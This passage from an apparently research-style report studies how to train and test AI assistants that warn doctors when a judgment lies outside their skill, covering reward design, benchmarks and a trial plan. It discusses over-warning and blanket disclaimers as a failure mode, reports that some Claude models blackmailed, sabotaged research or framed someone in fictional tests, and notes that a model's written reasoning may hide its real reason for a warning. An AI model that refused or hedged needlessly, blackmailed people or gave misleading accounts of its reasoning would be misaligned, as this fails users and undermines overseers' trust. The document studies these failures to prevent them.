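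2. Vary the user. The same mole could come from a cardiologist, a dermatologist, a family doctor, a cardiologist with a year's training in dermatology, or someone who does not mention a job. Record separately whether the user's judgment is right and whether there is good reason to think that it lies within the user's skill.
3. Write target replies that begin with a reason about the case, and mention competence only when that would change what the user should do.
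4. Continue the conversation. In some examples the user objects without giving a reason, and in others the user supplies a relevant fact.
5. Train the model on these replies, then reward it for good decisions about when to warn, with penalties for false warnings as well as missed ones.

The target replies might look like this:

| Situation | Target reply |
|---|---|
| A cardiologist reads a heart rhythm correctly | Draft the note |
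| A dermatologist calls a mole with an uneven border benign | Point out the border |
| A cardiologist calls the same mole benign | Point out the border and offer to send the photograph to a dermatologist |
| A cardiologist calls a mole benign, and there is no photograph | Mention that cardiology gives little feedback on moles, and offer to send a dermatologist a photograph |
| A cardiologist calls a mole benign, and a dermatologist agreed last month | Draft the note |

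Only one of these replies contains a competence warning. An uneven border that the assistant can see is reason enough to involve a dermatologist, so a referral based on it is not a warning about the professional's competence.

Yao and colleagues think a good training recipe should produce a model that keeps a firmly held answer when someone merely objects, gives more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and gives way more easily when it was less sure at first. None of the 13 versions did all three, but each behaviour appeared in some of them. The continued conversations would teach all three. If the cardiologist replies, "I've been a doctor for twenty years," the assistant should stand by what it said about the border and leave the decision to her. If she replies that she trained in dermatology first, it should drop any doubt about her skill but still maintain that the border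 is uneven.

A developer could set the reward to subtract five points for a missed warning, one for a false warning and nothing for a correct decision. A model that minimises its penalties will then warn whenever the chance that a warning is warranted exceeds one in six, which is the earlier threshold rule with a benefit five times the harm. The developer should score the model's reading of the photograph separately. Otherwise the model could get full marks by telling every cardiologist to consult a dermatologist, without examining the mole.

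People in the relevant fields should write and check the replies. Dermatologists can judge whether the remark about the border is right, and cardiologists can judge whether the wording is insulting. But if cardiologists also decided which warnings were warranted, the model would learn to warn them only about weaknesses they already recognised.

### Ways the training could fail

Even a reward that penalises false warnings can produce blanket disclaimers if the training cases are unlike ordinary work. Suppose the model warns whenever it sees signs that are present in 80% of the cases that warrant a warning and 10% of those that don't. To get plenty of examples, a developer makes half the training cases warrant a warning, but in practice only 5% do. About 89% of the model's warnings would then be correct in training, but only about 30% in practice.

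| Cases without the signs | Warranted a warning | Did not | Penalty for silence | Penalty for warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 training cases | 10 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| 1,000 cases in practice | 10 | 855 | 50 | 855 |

During training, the model loses fewer points by warning even when it detects no sign of a problem, so it learns to warn everyone. In the clinic, warning everyone would produce 855 false warnings for every ten warranted ones. A developer can avoid this by keeping the mix of training cases close to that of ordinary practice, or by giving less weight to cases that are rare in practice when calculating the reward.

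Stereotyping by job title is harder to prevent, because titles do carry information. If every cardiologist in the training data is poor at judging moles, the data won't teach the model to ask whether a cardiologist has other relevant training. A few exceptions would help, especially if the user mentions the relevant experience in ordinary language rather than as a credential. The model might also confuse skill with rank, since Mammen and colleagues found that models already respond strongly to rank. It could then warn a neonatal nurse who suspects an infection in a newborn, even though she may be better at spotting one than a doctor used to adult patients. Training should therefore include cases where the lower-ranking person is the better judge.

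Trying to avoid condescension can make a warning too vague to notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often mix their corrections of false claims with affirming phrases and hedges. In its study of 300 crowdworkers, the phrasing and structure of a correction were related to how well it changed people's beliefs. A reply that praises the cardiologist's careful examination, agrees that most moles are harmless and then suggests that a second opinion "could perhaps be considered" may please her but leave the melanoma untreated. Raters who reward tact would push the model towards such replies. A plainer warning would mention the mole's uneven border in the first sentence and leave out both the praise and any lecture about expertise.

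A warning can also hide the model's own ignorance. Suppose the cardiologist's photograph of the mole is too blurred for the assistant to interpret. If the assistant says only that cardiologists rarely get feedback on moles, the warning is true and sounds well informed, but it hides the actual problem. The assistant should tell her that it can't read the photograph, so that she can take a better one. A developer could check for this failure by asking the model to read each photograph many times, as Guo and colleagues did. If the model questions the cardiologist's skill mainly when its own readings vary, its warnings reflect its own uncertainty more than her ability.

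The model's written reasoning may not reveal why it gave a warning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore cite the lack of feedback in cardiology when it had reacted only to the word "nurse" or "doctor". Anthropic's interpretability team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity, which might eventually reveal the actual reason. For now, a simpler check is to change the job title and see whether the warning changes.

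### How far the training would carry over

A developer cannot train a model on every profession and every kind of judgment, so the model would have to apply what it learned to new cases. The closest precedent is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which concerns much worse behaviour than a missing warning. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models had blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

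Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. This is the best available support for target replies that give reasons, although the reasons here were about ethics rather than moles.

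The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These looked quite different from the tests, but training on them matched the best result from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. A developer could similarly write a short account of when and why to question a professional's competence, and have a model revise each reply in the training data to fit it.

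Training a model directly on cases similar to those in the test improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits. This suggests that a model trained to warn cardiologists who assess moles might pass a test on such cases but fail to warn a tax lawyer who drafts a patent.

Training a model to give competence warnings is also harder than training it not to blackmail people. A developer can aim for no blackmail at all, but a model can easily warn too often, and the right rate of warnings differs between a dermatologist, a cardiologist and a doctor covering for a colleague. Teaching the model the reasons for warning may help it tell these cases apart, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether a model taught this way can make such distinctions.

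Developers can make progress on failures they can measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, without making them less capable. Developers would first need a benchmark for competence warnings, and better scores on it would not guarantee better warnings in a clinic.

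By December 2026, broad changes in character looked less likely. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, developers may have less reason to worry, as Claude's constitution does, that a narrow habit could spread through a model's whole character, but they also have less reason to expect a useful habit to spread. The same training could leave the assistant silent when a lawyer needs a warning and still make it hedge with cardiologists about hearts, because the cardiologists' questions look much more like its training examples.

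## Testing whether the warnings are right and useful

A developer needs a test that catches both missed warnings and needless ones. A model that passes may still help no one, because doctors could ignore good warnings, or obey them and send hundreds of healthy patients to specialists. An evaluation must therefore cover the model's replies, the decisions people make with them, and what happens to patients.

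### The model alone

A matched test repeats the same request and changes one detail at a time. Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to draft a note reading "benign mole, no follow-up", and there is no photograph. The doctor is either a dermatologist or a cardiologist. In half the versions, the patient's record shows that the mole has doubled in size since spring and has bled, which makes "no follow-up" a mistake. In the other half, the record shows no such changes and the mole is harmless.

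| User | Judgment is right | Judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist (within her skill) | Draft the note | Point out the growth and bleeding |
| Cardiologist (outside her skill) | Draft the note, mention that cardiology gives little feedback on moles, and offer to send a dermatologist a photograph | Point out the growth and bleeding, and recommend a dermatologist instead of a second look, because cardiology gives little feedback on moles |

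A model that responds only to mistakes, regardless of who is asking, would give the dermatologist the right reply both times and the cardiologist an incomplete one both times. It would score 50% without tracking anyone's competence. A model that detected the bleeding but recommended a specialist to every user would also score 50%.

The average score can't tell these models apart. A stricter rule would count a set of four as passed only if all four replies are right, and both models would then score zero. The developer should also compare how often the model gives competence warnings to users outside their skill and to users within it:

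$$\text{tracking} = P(\text{competence warning} \mid \text{outside}) - P(\text{competence warning} \mid \text{within})$$

It helps to calculate this difference separately for right and wrong judgments. If it is 60 percentage points when the user is wrong and 5 when the user is right, the model is mostly reacting to mistakes.

The test should include heart tracings as well as moles. If every item were about moles, a model could pass by learning to warn cardiologists. On heart tracings, the dermatologist needs the warning and the cardiologist does not, so a model can't predict the right reply from the job title or the subject alone.

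Another check is to swap the users' job titles and compare the medical facts in the replies. The remark about the user's experience should change, but the replies should treat bleeding as equally worrying whoever reports it. Models may well fail this check, since Mammen and colleagues found that they lean further towards an endorsed answer when the endorser has a higher rank.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *ROUNDS* that a developer has to make the swap carefully. They had seven models diagnose 1,035 written cases, then told each model that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. After the clinicians' opinion, accuracy fell by 4.6 to 38.2 points, depending on the model. In one set of 99 skin cases, average accuracy was 61.0% after the neighbours' opinion and 34.1% after the clinicians'.

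But the two messages differed in more than their source. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini got 64.9% right when the source was described as a clinician and 71.8% when it was described as a neighbour. That 7-point gap is about half the model's gap in the main comparison, so other differences between the conversations may explain the rest. Similarly, if a test changed anything besides the job title, those other changes could affect its result.

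The form of the request also matters. The models in *ROUNDS* averaged 76.9% when choosing from a list of diagnoses and 57.0% when producing their own. A test that offered a choice between "warn" and "do not warn" would probably overstate a model's skill in the same way. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, models generally objected less to a false statement when a request for reading material mentioned it in passing than when they were asked directly whether it was true. Only 65.3% of replies to the passing mentions contained any pushback. The doctor in the test should therefore ask for a note, as she would at work, rather than ask whether she is right.

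Somebody then has to score the replies, and *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) is a useful precedent. It contains 3,433 requests that conflict with a clause in a Russian professional code of ethics. Each is paired with a legitimate request set in the same situation, which exposes models that refuse everything. The scoring records separately whether the model did what the user asked, whether the content broke the clause, and whether the model warned or refused. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings accompanied content that broke the clause.

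A test of competence warnings should likewise give separate scores for the drafted note, the medical reason and the remark about skill. If another language model does the scoring, people need to check its scores. Fang and colleagues used a model to match free-text diagnoses to answer options, but two physicians who reviewed a sample confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted.

### What current benchmarks cover

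Apparently no published benchmark for professional use separately scores whether a model tells users that a question lies outside their skill. An obvious candidate is OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases in which a model must reply to a clinician, each with scoring criteria from physicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* lists writing and documentation as one of the benchmark's three areas, so it could include a request much like the cardiologist's. The physicians' criteria may reward a remark about the user's experience in some cases, but readers couldn't tell from the overall score out of 100 whether a model makes such remarks to the right people.

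PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, sets 100 tasks in electronic health records across 21 specialties. It checks whether the model leaves the record in the correct state and whether its reasoning and documentation are sound. A model could meet both standards without considering whether the doctor who gave the instruction was a good judge of the matter.

*TenetBench* may touch on this subject, because codes of ethics commonly tell professionals to stay within their competence. But it tests whether the model's text breaks a clause of a code, and it leaves out duties that a professional can break only through what they later do with the text. For example, a cardiologist's note about a mole may be properly written even if the cardiologist isn't competent to judge the mole.

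Other benchmarks measure how well a model handles the limits of its own role. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher and Elliott, 2026) tested whether 23 chatbots gave legal advice and whether they referred users to lawyers. Under the scoring rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), a model earns credit for including a disclaimer or referral when its advice stands in for a professional's, and for omitting one when nobody needs it. That is the right balance, but this report is about warning users who are themselves professionals.

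Tests of sycophancy cover the case warning better than the competence warning. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) counts it as a failure when a model abandons a correct diagnosis under pressure from the user. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) varies how far a patient's belief is from the truth. A model could do well on both by keeping its correct answers whoever disagrees, without ever detecting that a professional is judging outside their field, such as a cardiologist assessing a mole.

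### The person with the model

The next question is whether people decide better when they receive the warnings. He and colleagues measured reliance with two ratios, both of which use only cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct switches to the AI}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

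$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct refusals to switch}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose the cardiologist and her assistant disagree about 30 moles, and we could compare what she does with and without a competence warning.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | 16 |
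| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 7 |

Without the warning, she correctly switches to the AI's answer in 12 of 20 possible cases and correctly refuses it in 6 of 10, so her AI reliance and self-reliance are both 0.6. With the warning, her AI reliance rises to 0.8 and her self-reliance falls to 0.3. She gets 19 final answers right instead of 18, which looks like a tiny improvement.

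The ratios show that she has mainly become more likely to defer to the assistant. Someone who switched at random in 60% of disagreements would score 0.6 and 0.4, and random switching at any other rate would also give a total of 1. A total above 1 therefore suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad. Her total falls from 1.2 to 1.1. With a weaker assistant, right in 10 of the 30 disagreements and wrong in 20, the same change in her habits would cut her correct answers from 18 to 14.

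These ratios are reliable only when they are calculated from many cases. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was wrong on only two questions in each batch of six, so one answer could move a person's self-reliance from 0 to 1. Comparing groups is therefore safer than drawing conclusions about one doctor.

For competence warnings, a more serious problem is that neither ratio includes cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, as a table in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows. If the cardiologist and the assistant both call a melanoma harmless, a warning that sends the patient to a dermatologist could save his life, but it wouldn't change either ratio. Evaluators should therefore record referrals as a separate outcome, along with what the dermatologist found.

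In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) define two further measures over all cases. Opportunity is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and risk is the share where the person is wrong and the AI is right. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. For each item, they used the most common answer among three raters.

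Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and only the model was right on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of items (65.3% plus 12.7%).

When Sonnet suggested three possible answers with reasons, the raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for unassisted raters. This implies that the share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and raters got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%. The pattern was similar when Google's Gemini model was used to divide the task into parts. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not prove that the assistance caused the difference.

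A competence warning could likewise keep the cardiologist from correcting some of the assistant's mistakes, while her average accuracy stayed about the same. An evaluator who looked only at the average would miss this.

The full potential gain may be hard to achieve. Shi and colleagues tested ways of choosing between a person's answer and a model's, using 260 combinations of data, confidence scores and human-model pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model alone. A system that warns people about their limits faces much the same problem of deciding whose answer to trust.

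### Skill that changes during the test

People may also improve while researchers are measuring them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems. They asked online raters to check whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. In the first round, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time on 1,918 sentences, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time.

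In the second round, the researchers tested different kinds of help on the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. Unassisted raters got 67.3% of these right, while raters who saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, got 73.3%. Some displays that included the verdict made raters less accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

By the third round, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of the full set and 74.1% of the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and adding its reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

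Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. The raters came from the same pool each time, but the researchers did not track individuals, so the weaker ones may have dropped out. Either way, an estimate from the first round would have been out of date by the third. An AI that was right 79% of the time would have been more accurate than the average rater at the start and less accurate at the end. An assistant that told the cardiologist in January that she was a poor judge of moles would need to check again before repeating the warning in June, especially if she had been getting biopsy results since.

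### Outcomes for patients

Better decisions should eventually mean healthier patients, but serious harm is rare enough that proving it takes a very large trial. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Suppose a new trial aims to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

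where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the standard 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.020 and 0.015, the answer is about 10,800 patients per group.

That assumes that every patient's result is independent of the others. But patients who see the same doctor tend to have somewhat similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians allow for this clustering by multiplying the sample by

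$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per doctor and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between doctors. With 100 patients per doctor and $\rho = 0.01$, the sample nearly doubles, to about 21,500 patients and 215 doctors per group.

Measuring what a competence warning adds to a case warning would take still more patients. If case warnings reduced failures to 1.5% and adding competence warnings reduced them to 1.3%, a trial would need about 54,000 patients per group to detect the difference, before adjusting for clustering.

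A trial that includes every visit needs far more patients. Suppose only 5% of visits involve a judgment outside the doctor's skill, and the warnings cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5% in those visits alone. The failure rate across all visits would fall only from 2.0% to 1.975%, and the trial would need nearly 4.9 million patients per group to detect the difference. Researchers should run the detector silently for everyone and count only the visits where it would give a competence warning.

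They could also make accuracy the main outcome. They would need about 1,250 cases per group to detect a fall in wrong judgments from 30% to 25%, again before adjusting for clustering. The Kenyan results are a reason to check those judgments against biopsies or a specialist's examination, because the officers' notes improved without a reliable change in how their patients fared.

### A trial that could settle the question

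A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors to three groups. In the first, the assistant would draft notes and give no warnings. In the second, it would also give case warnings. In the third, it would do both and add a competence warning when the matter seemed to lie outside the doctor's validated skill. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the competence warning.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
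|---|---|
| Accuracy | A dermatologist examines every mole in the trial, without knowing the doctor's group |
| False alarms | Count case warnings about harmless moles, and competence warnings to doctors who judge moles as well as dermatologists do |
| Later trust | Compare how often doctors act on correct warnings in the first month and the last |
| Skill retained | Test doctors without the assistant at the start and the end, on photographs with known biopsy results |

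The dermatologist has to examine the moles that doctors decided to leave alone, or the trial would miss the most dangerous mistakes. These exams also protect patients in the group without warnings, because the clinic can call them back if their doctor missed a melanoma. As a result, the trial could not compare deaths from missed melanomas between the groups, but it would be far too small to do that anyway.

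All three groups should have the same button for sending a photograph to a dermatologist. If only the competence warning came with the button, doctors might refer more patients because the button made it easy, and the researchers would wrongly credit the warning. The researchers should assign doctors rather than patients to the groups, since a doctor who reads a warning about one mole may remember it when she sees the next. They should also balance the groups within each clinic, so that differences between clinics do not distort the comparison.

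The trial should run for at least several months, because doctors may follow the first few warnings out of curiosity and ignore later ones. They may also learn to recognise melanoma from the dermatologist's replies, or come to depend on the assistant and get worse without it. The skill tests would distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers should report results separately for moles where the assistant had no photograph or could not interpret the one it had, because a competence warning can add the most in those cases. If the warning improves accuracy only then, developers could have the assistant give it only then. If it does not help even in those cases, developers would have little reason to train a model to comment on a doctor's competence.
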